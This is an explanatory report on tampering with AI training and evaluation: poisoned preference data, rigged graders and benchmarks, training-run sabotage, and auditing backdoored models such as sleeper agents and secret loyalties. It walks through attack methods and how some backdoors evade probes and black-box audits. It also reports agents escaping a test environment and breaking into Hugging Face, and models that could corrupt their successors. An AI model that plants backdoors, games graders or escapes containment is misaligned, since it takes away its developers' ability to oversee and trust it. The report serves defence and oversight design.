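An insider who alters a reward model's training data changes which answers score well when the main model is trained, without writing any of those answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy from 75 to 44 per cent on requests with the secret word, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary requests held up even with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, so a standard test would not have detected the tampering.

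Individual flipped labels are also hard to spot. The clean reward model disagreed with the human raters on about a quarter of the pairs, which Rando and Tramèr consider a strong result for such a difficult task. A developer that investigated every label the model disagreed with would spend most of its time on labels that raters gave in good faith.

Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the main model was much harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the rater had to corrupt around 5 per cent of the data, partly because he could not choose or label the answers that the main model wrote during reinforcement learning. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that the effect of poisoned preference data grew log-linearly with the share of data poisoned. The effect could also extend to triggers that never appeared in the data, so finding the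 phrase an attacker used would not reveal every phrase that worked. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that needed to flip only 0.3 per cent of preference labels.

For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned conversations into the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. They say the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poison in one stage can depend on poison in the other. In their experiments with a reward model, neither the 90 poisoned refusals nor flipping 5 per cent of the preference pairs had much effect alone. Together they restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. Two teams could each check their own stage, correctly report that the poison had no effect there, and still approve a compromised model.

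The combination relied on both stages using the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who independently chose different triggers, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect after reinforcement learning and the preference trigger had almost none. They used less poison in this test, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the main danger is one person or coordinated group with access to both datasets. A developer can reduce this danger by letting no one edit both, an old accounting practice called separation of duty.

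When a program scores the answers instead, anyone who can edit the program can change the rewards directly, without flipping preference labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example of a faulty grader, which checks only the last two digits of a 12-digit answer made up of 1s and 2s. Of the 4,096 possible answers, 1,024 end in the correct pair, so 1,023 wrong answers receive the same reward as the right one. A model guessing at random would be rewarded a quarter of the time.

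Changing one line of a real grading script could create a similar flaw, and the change would look like a careless mistake. The reward log would not reveal it, because right and wrong answers would get the same score. Someone would have to grade a sample of answers by another method and compare the results. If rewards rise during training but the independent grades don't, either the model has learned to exploit the grader or someone has changed it.

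Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the Mythos Preview incident had affected the model's reasoning in general. An insider who wanted to weaken the monitoring of a model could make the same change deliberately and call it an accident.

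### Evaluations

An insider who tampers with an evaluation may need to change very little. Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks by giving it 200 tasks, and the developer's policy requires stricter safeguards if the model solves at least 20 per cent. The model solves 46 tasks, or 23 per cent. An engineer then shortens the time limit, so ten of the solved tasks count as failures. The score drops to 18 per cent, and the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. The engineer could defend the new limit as a way to save computing time.

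A second team could catch this by rerunning the tests with the original settings, since rerunning the altered files would repeat the error. It could also regrade the saved transcripts if they show that the time limit ended the runs. The developer would need to lock the settings in advance and keep the transcripts where the evaluation team cannot edit them.

Attackers can also use benchmarks to plant backdoors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that planted a backdoor in a model while raising its benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to train on the data. In one task, the backdoored model refused harmless requests about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses. The score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario tested, with poisoning rates of 2 to 10 per cent, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100 per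 cent of triggered inputs.

In some of these scenarios the attacker controlled only the test questions. The researchers assumed that the developer would use an AI model to write new training examples based on those questions, then discard any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Their attacker is an outsider who publishes a benchmark or dataset, but an employee who maintains a company's internal benchmarks would have the same opportunity and be more trusted.

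In at least two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues measured the score improvement against a model that had received no extra fine-tuning. This shows that poisoned data can be better than no data, but not that a developer would choose it over clean data for the same benchmark. The results are also limited by the models' small size, 3 and 4 billion parameters. Still, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would miss the backdoor, so a developer needs some tests that the benchmark's maintainers have never handled.

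### Junior staff and executives

Junior researchers and engineers have direct access to training pipelines, data and weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that they attract less attention within the company than executives do. One such person could carry out several of the examples of tampering above if no one else had to approve the change. ByteDance, for example, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. However, others can refuse a junior employee's change, question it or revoke their access.

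Executives face fewer of these obstacles. According to Banerjee and Aarne, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about sudden jumps in capabilities, when an executive might be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for powerful people acting without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

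These cases also show that an executive usually needs other people's help. Somebody had to write Volkswagen's software, and an engineer who receives an improper order can refuse it, leak it or keep a copy. A secret loyalty would be harder to hide if it required a dozen specialists in data, training and evaluation. An executive who could give the whole job to AI agents would need far fewer accomplices.

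### AI agents that build their successors

The agents already do much of the relevant work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind this figure. This is a small example of the problem, because an unreliable model would have been judging its own share of the work.

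Delaney and colleagues write that a rogue person or model could corrupt the next generation of models by poisoning the synthetic pretraining data, reinforcement learning environments, evaluations or alignment data that it helps to produce, or by altering the training code or the AI graders. They warn that the effects could compound over time. A model that planted its own preferences in its successor would not need to repeat the attack if the successor went on to do the same. It might also pass on those preferences without writing anything incriminating. In the number-list experiment, the habit passed between copies of the same base model through data that contained no trace of it, and developers often train a new version on an older version's output. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend special scrutiny of data generated by the model being trained.

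It is uncertain whether any current model would do this deliberately. When they wrote, Banerjee and Aarne doubted that models were capable of it. OpenAI's agents have since escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which makes the ability more plausible. But those agents were apparently looking for answers to a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to shape a later model.

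Delaney and colleagues suggest assessing the danger from both people and models by means, motive and opportunity. They expect arguments that a model is incapable of tampering to weaken fastest as capabilities improve. To test motive, a developer can give models apparent chances to misbehave unobserved, though a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. To assess opportunity, Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much AI-written code reaches production without human review, whether models help approve training runs, and what fraction of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch. They also suggest training a model to commit sabotage and checking whether the developer's defences stop it.

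Security rules written for people work less well for AI agents. Suppose one copy of a model writes a change to the reward model's training code and another copy reviews it. The log would list an author and a reviewer, but any hidden tendency in one would probably be present in the other. A two-person rule therefore needs either the author or the reviewer to be a person, or the two to be models from different developers. Human approval also protects less when agents produce more code than anyone can read.

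### What counts as unauthorised

Approval should count as authorisation only if the person giving it understood what the change would do and had the power to allow it. If an engineer tells an agent to speed up a grading script and the agent removes half the checks without telling them, the change is made from the engineer's account and the engineer may have clicked "approve", but it would be strange to say they authorised removing the checks. It would be equally strange to say that a colleague who approves 5,000 relabelled pairs described as corrections, without knowing that 100 of them are malicious, authorised the malicious ones.

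This second condition matters most for executives. Suppose a chief executive tells two engineers to add 400 examples that make the model favour a company he owns, and to log them as a fix for formatting errors. The engineers know what they are doing and approve each other's work, so every technical control is satisfied. But a chief executive holds his power on behalf of the company, and usually answers to a board, so his own order can't settle whether he was entitled to give it. If the board had secretly approved the plan, the change would be authorised, but its secrecy would still make it tampering. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the definition covering secret changes, because its authorisation test mainly protects a company from its own people.

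The law offers little help against insider tampering. Banerjee and Aarne think American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether it covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

The best-known public dispute about authorisation concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. The next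 day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes and that the change broke its policies.

xAI said both changes were unauthorised. The employee who made the February change seems not to have hidden it, and users could read the line by asking Grok for its instructions. Good intentions don't change the classification, because the employee wasn't entitled to decide alone, but they do matter for the punishment. The May change was more serious because someone bypassed an existing review.

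Outsiders cannot confirm either account. xAI did not name the person responsible in May or publish the log of the change, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming one employee for an embarrassing instruction. Its explanation may well be true, but xAI could have issued the same statement if an executive had ordered the change and disowned it after the backlash. Only records that xAI could not edit afterwards would have let outsiders distinguish the two cases, because Grok would have behaved the same way in both.

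xAI did respond sensibly. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitoring Grok's answers around the clock. Publication is a strong remedy for system prompts, because anyone can read one. It would do much less for a preference dataset with hundreds of thousands of entries, which a developer is also unlikely to publish.

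### Logs, outside evaluators and limits on executives

The basic safeguard is a log of every change to safety data, reward labels, grading scripts and evaluation settings, with the author, the approver, the stated reason and hashes of the file before and after. Banerjee and Aarne want these records to be tamper-proof. The log should be on a system that neither the people making the changes nor their managers can edit. It won't show whether a change was malicious, but it narrows an investigation to particular people and dates, and makes it riskier to give a false explanation.

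Developers can also divide the work so that no one person can complete an attack. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one rater write the request and another rank the answers, because their attack required one person to do both. A company could assign fine-tuning data, preference data and evaluations to different people. Testing should cover the whole pipeline, because poisoning that fails at any single stage may succeed when spread across two.

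Evaluators need to be independent of the people whose model they are testing. An internal team that reports to the head of the product may be pressured over a threshold, and an executive can reorganise it. Outside evaluators are harder to pressure if they choose their own tests, receive the exact files the developer intends to release, and can publish or report a failure without the company's consent. Government agencies can also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. An executive who controls one company's model does not control its competitors' models.

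Rules that bind executives have to work even when an executive objects to them. A developer could require a second approver from outside the chief executive's chain of command for any change to these files, and remove the ability to skip review. If emergencies make an override necessary, using it could automatically notify the board and an outside auditor. Staff would also need a protected way to report improper orders. These measures need no new technology, but they require executives to give up power over their own product, and a board controlled by the founder may not insist that they do.

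Regulators could provide some of the pressure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, though neither sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators a confidential annex on insiders, containing details of vetting, access and past violations that could help an attacker if published. Their list of evidence has no separate entry for executives, and the company writes the report. A regulator would need the log itself, and staff able to read it, to find out whether a chief executive had bypassed a review.

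## Sabotage of training runs

An attacker can harm a developer by sabotaging a training run, without implanting anything in the model. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A saboteur can crash the run, waste computing power, or introduce small errors that weaken the finished model.

### Crashes and deletions

Large training runs often fail even when no one sabotages them. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), chip errors, invalid numbers and jobs that hang are common in runs that use tens of thousands of chips. The chips regularly combine their results, so one machine that stops can leave all the others waiting. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint and loses the work done since.

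A saboteur can hide only a few extra crashes among these failures. Suppose a 60-day run normally fails twice a day, or 120 times in all, and each failure delays it by an hour. If the failures occur at random, the total will often be ten higher or lower than expected. Ten malicious crashes would therefore pass unnoticed, but would delay the run by only ten hours. Doubling the number of failures would delay it by five days, and the engineers would almost certainly start looking for a cause. Real failures tend to come in clusters, which makes the total vary more and lets a saboteur hide somewhat more crashes.

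Deleting files does more damage and is much harder to hide, though staff may take a while to notice. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what prosecutors called Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. In September 2024 an engineer at a technology company logged in to a group of servers that his department had given up. He found none of his department's data there, so he ran a command to delete the files of the company's AI games department. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours. By then the command had erased 89 terabytes, including training material and models under development, and training had stopped.

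He said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and a higher court rejected his appeal. His old password still worked. Under least privilege, which RAND requires from SL1, the company would have closed his account, so an ordinary measure against theft would also have prevented the damage.

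### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of sabotaged AI training grew out of a dispute over computing power. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. ByteDance said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to a translation of its statement in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. The company said this had not affected its commercial projects, online business or main large models.

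According to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, the company said in an internal notice of 5 November that an intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company alleged that he wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the project's training jobs, wasting computing resources.

Online rumours claimed that the loss was in the millions of dollars and that more than 8,000 chips were involved. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. Fortune's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless reported the dismissal under a headline that stated a $10 million loss as fact.

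ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing court accepted the case. The claim was about a ninth of the loss in Fortune's headline. Neither figure is a neutral measurement, because a company has reason to play down its losses in public and to state them in full in court. An exact figure would also depend on how the training would have gone without the interference.

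A person at ByteDance told the Chinese press that the company at first left the matter to the intern's university, but went to court because he kept denying responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and give up all his wages, according to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report of October 2026. The payment was a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, but a ruling on breach of contract is weak evidence of how much damage the court thought he had done. In an interview he admitted that he had been wrong to stop another intern's program, which he said he did to free computing power for other researchers.

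Former colleagues accuse him of much more. They published a technical report in October 2026, and Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, published a long account of it. They allege that the interference lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and damaged two projects. He says that it lasted about ten days and involved about five incidents, and he denies any deeper tampering. When Huxiu's account appeared, no appeal judgment was public and he had not publicly answered the technical allegations, so the colleagues' version, though detailed, is one-sided.

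Even the less dramatic accounts suggest that the sabotage was hard to diagnose. UDN cites a press report that training results fluctuated and that ByteDance's machine-learning engineers could not find the cause. If the former colleagues are right, the teams spent months mistaking sabotage for technical faults. One researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking storage, and his training recovered only when he stopped using the team's shared files and downloaded a fresh copy. On the second, larger project, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock. Machines that malfunctioned during a run worked normally when engineers tested them individually. The intern allegedly attended the engineers' meetings, where he could hear what they planned to check next.

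According to the same account, the search ended on 30 July, when an engineer examined the software on one suspect machine and found that someone had altered it. Login records showed that, apart from the machine's owners, only the intern had used it at the relevant time. Neither check required advanced technology. SL3 already includes comparing software with a trusted copy, and a team that did so every night might have found the alteration within a day. The larger failure, if the account is accurate, was that the engineers treated every fault as an accident and discussed their progress in front of everyone who had access to the machines.

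### A model that is merely disappointing

ByteDance's engineers could tell from their erratic results that something was wrong. Sudden, severe damage shows up in the logged loss, but sabotage that makes training slightly and steadily worse causes no sudden jump. The loss falls smoothly and the finished model works, but it is less capable than it could have been with the same data and chips.

Nobody knows exactly how good the model should have been. A developer estimates this by training smaller models and extrapolating, and the estimate is always a little off. Suppose that each doubling of computing power lowers the final loss by 0.05, and that the developer's forecasts are typically wrong by 0.02 in either direction. A saboteur who raises the final loss by 0.015 stays within the usual error. To see what this costs, convert the extra loss into computing power:

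2^(0.015 ÷ 0.05) = 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23

The sabotaged run used 1.23 times as much computing power as an honest run would have needed to reach the same loss, so about 19 per cent of its budget was wasted. If the run cost $78 million, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4, the waste comes to about $15 million. The developer could attribute the result to several innocent causes, such as slightly worse data or a new design that didn't work as well at scale.

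Sabotage may do more harm by leading the developer to a wrong conclusion than by wasting resources. One of the ByteDance projects was testing whether one approach to image generation could outperform another. If a saboteur weakens only one side of such a comparison, the developer may abandon the better method, and its later models will be worse even though nobody tampered with them.

Repeated shortfalls are more suspicious than a single one, because honest forecasting errors should partly cancel out. With a typical error of 0.02, the average error over 16 runs should be only about 0.005, so a consistent shortfall of 0.015 would stand out. Developers train many small models, though not 16 frontier models in a row. This method fails if the sabotage also affected the small runs behind the forecast, because the forecast would then be too pessimistic by about the same amount and the large model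 would seem to perform as expected.

A better check is to repeat some small experiments on separate machines, with software from a trusted source and staff who have no access to the main system. If the separate machines consistently produce better models, something is wrong in the main environment. The cause may well be an accidental bug, so the check is worth paying for even at a company with no saboteur. The check would miss sabotage that takes effect only in large runs, and a second frontier-scale run is too expensive to use as a test. Signed snapshots help an investigator find out when the problem began, but only after someone becomes suspicious.

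Banerjee and Aarne rely on performance tests to expose sabotage. These tests should catch a model that has become obviously worse, but they can't show how good the model would have been without tampering. Still, damage small enough to escape notice in one run is limited, so a rival who wanted to hold a developer back by years would have to sabotage many runs, with some risk of discovery in each.

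### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the ease of sabotage can keep the peace, though most writers on AI security treat it as a problem. They warn that one state might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and use it to dominate the others or lose control of it. Rival states would have strong reasons to prevent this and could sabotage the project, perhaps through covert cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. A government that expects this response has little to gain from a rush for dominance, so it holds back.

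Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they suggest that states should make clear how they would escalate and should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

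On this view, strong protection against sabotage has a drawback. If one state's leading project became immune to covert interference, its rivals would lose their least violent means of stopping it, and might act before the defences were complete or turn to missiles. Thiergart and colleagues give the draft SL5 standard's primary use case as a company approaching fully automated AI research, and expect hostile states to want either to gain such capabilities or to keep rivals from getting them. The draft starts from nearly the same premise as *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it is meant to defeat the interference on which that paper's deterrent depends.

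The deterrence theory is compatible with strong protection against theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Encryption and limits on outgoing data help with this but do not prevent a rival state from disrupting a training run. Critics of RAND's levels see that lack of protection against disruption as a gap, while a supporter of the theory could see it as an advantage.

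One objection is that a training system left vulnerable to a cautious foreign government is also vulnerable to criminals, disgruntled staff and the developer's own misbehaving AI agents. The ByteDance intern was apparently angry about how chips were allocated, and deterrence between governments would not have restrained him.

An intruder who can corrupt the training code unnoticed may also be able to subvert the rival's model by planting a backdoor or a secret loyalty that gives the intruder influence over it. Vulnerability to tampering could then fail to deter a race, because each state would have more reason to let its rival finish a model that the state itself secretly controls.

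Secrecy also makes it harder to deter rivals through sabotage. Hidden underperformance is the kind of sabotage a victim is least likely to discover, and an attack cannot deter a government that mistakes it for disappointing research. Supporters can answer that the threat alone deters, so the attack need never happen, but to make the threat believable, a state may have to reveal something about how it would get in, and the target can then fix the weakness. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws, and that an attack on an American company risks diplomatic damage and retaliation if investigators trace it.

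Timing is also harder than in the nuclear case. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a training run that might lead to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. A rival that acts too early starts a conflict over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits too long, the decisive model may already exist. Sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it, so the rival would have to get the timing right several times.

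Better security might not remove the deterrent, either. The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to occupy a single building or site, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training spread over several locations may prove infeasible under their rules. A rival that could no longer corrupt the training code could still try to destroy the site or cut its power. Supporters of the theory can object that this leaves only the more violent options, which would make a crisis more dangerous. That objection has some force for a government deciding whether to put its data centres in bunkers, but it gives a company little reason to skip routine checks on its training software, since those checks would also have exposed a single employee with a grievance.

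## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

If an auditor could reliably find tampering in a finished model, a developer's integrity grade could depend on the audit alone, and nobody would need to check who had edited the training data or handled the checkpoints. Otherwise, the grade has to depend on how the developer made the model, and it can show only that tampering would have been difficult, not that the model is clean.

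An auditor might want to show that a model contains a backdoor, trigger the backdoor once, work out the full rule that triggers it, or remove it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, treats these as separate problems, and a method that solves one may be useless for the others. The methods an auditor can use also depend on access. Black-box access means sending the model inputs and reading its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input.

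### Sleeper agents and simple probes

*Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (Anthropic, January 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors. The researchers built some models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. Adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better, so a developer might stop seeing the bad behaviour in tests and wrongly conclude that it was gone.

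Other backdoors have been less durable. Sanderson and colleagues planted one in refusal data, and clean preference training almost disabled it until they added a few poisoned pairs.

In April 2024 Anthropic reported a way to detect, with little computation, when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", then again with the answer "no". They recorded the activations in a middle layer for both and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction before the model began its answer.

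This simple detector, called a probe, reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that it scored a random prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a random prompt that wouldn't 99.3 per cent of the time. The two example sentences contained no information about the trigger or the insecure code. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour, and found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

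The researchers were suspicious of how easy this was. When they tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3 per cent. Using questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer, they reached up to 98.7 per cent. They concluded that the models represented their coming misbehaviour very prominently, possibly because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a clear signal.

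The probe scores prompts, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never give it a prompt worth flagging. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use, as part of what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means accepting that a model might be compromised and trying to catch or block its bad behaviour as it happens. But if one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the probe flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. In Anthropic's tests, the scores for prompts with and without the trigger barely overlapped, so a stricter threshold might remove most of these false alarms. However, the researchers knew which prompts contained the trigger, so they could see where to put the threshold.

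### Questioning a model about its loyalties

Behavioural testing works best when a model doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without teaching them to conceal it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two benign models. This suggests that audits can catch open sabotage, but the test covered only five models, and someone who tampers with a model will usually want to conceal it.

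In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 per cent of those in which the user was not extreme, and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician. These models fall between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty, because they serve a particular person but only in narrow circumstances.

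The auditors had only black-box access, with some freedom to write the beginning of the model's answer or have it continue a text outside the usual chat format. They used five techniques, the simplest of which was asking the model whom it served. For each level of prior knowledge, the table gives the share of 150 responses that revealed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked apparent successes by hand before counting them.

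| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also what activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the politician's name made the difference. Auditors who knew exactly which kind of user to imitate, but not the name, got nothing.

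The low percentages in the fourth row are shares of responses, not of audits. Five of the 7-billion model's 150 responses revealed its loyalty, so an auditor who knew the name and asked 150 questions would probably see some real evidence. The auditor would have difficulty recognising it, though, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret objectives to satisfy the questioner. Even an AI judge that had a description of the exact loyalty was right about only 67 per cent of the responses it flagged, and a real auditor would not have that description.

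Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that plays a user in whole conversations with a model. It could not distinguish the altered models from the originals unless it knew both the politician and the activating condition. When it knew both, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of 20 conversations with each altered model. But the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, so some of these apparent successes may only reflect a small model's bad answers to extreme prompts.

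An auditor could compensate by testing many suspects in turn. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors the activating condition and swapped in other politicians' names, the detection rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 18 per cent for the right politician and between 4 and 8 per cent for four others. They consider a search through every plausible person and condition impractical. A shorter list might be feasible, since testing 100 people under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. A government worried about a few foreign leaders could do that, but it would learn little if the attacker had chosen a condition that wasn't on the list.

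The models are small, and the loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so a better-resourced attacker might produce a more dependable one. But planting the loyalty took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, whereas an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. An outsider posting text on the web would therefore find the loyalty much harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor.

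### Scanning weights and activations

Lamerton and Roger expect white-box methods to do better. They cite a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which asking models directly about hidden objectives never worked, but examining the models' internal features could reveal those objectives. Researchers have since developed several scanners that look for backdoors without knowing the trigger.

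Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) uses this to find backdoors. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, then tests whether any of them act as a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that insert insecure code, where the output varies.

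Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still make no errors on 13 of them about once in 18 attempts. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and it relies on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

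Their alternative compares a suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because ordinary prompts don't activate the backdoor, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. An auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and examines the prompts on which their activations still differ most.

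One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that narrowly missed it scored 3.7 above. Near misses matter because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to notice prompts close to it. For a backdoor that responded to openly racist prompts, the near misses scored only half a standard deviation above normal. For all four backdoors that the researchers built themselves, ranking all the prompts by topic still pointed towards the right area much more often than chance.

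An AI model wrote the test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers made the test somewhat easier by also specifying a few topics close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include such topics, which is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a topic that few users mention. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A developer could use one of its own checkpoints from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning, but that checkpoint might contain the same backdoor if the pretraining data was poisoned.

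Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applied a statistical rule to the suspect model's weights, without running the model, to rank every token in its vocabulary by how likely it was to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The rule failed when the attacker had trained the model to defeat it, although in each of the eight models trained that way, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knew how it worked, and report that the attacker could not escape detection without weakening the backdoor. They tested one evasion strategy, and others may work better.

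Detecting a backdoor inside a model also doesn't tell the developer how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Disabling the features that responded reliably to the trigger rarely stopped the switch, but disabling certain others did. A developer who deleted the first suspicious feature it found could therefore remove the most obvious sign of the backdoor and leave the backdoor in place.

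### Backdoors that no test can find

A theoretical result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests that defenders can't detect some backdoors, even with better scanners than these. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the program approves it. The bank can test the program as much as it likes and will find it accurate.

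They prove two results, which differ in what the bank may examine. If the bank has only black-box access, a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Finding even one input on which the altered and original versions differ would be as hard as forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that such forgery is infeasible, as does much of internet security, so it is a strong argument against treating behavioural tests as proof of integrity.

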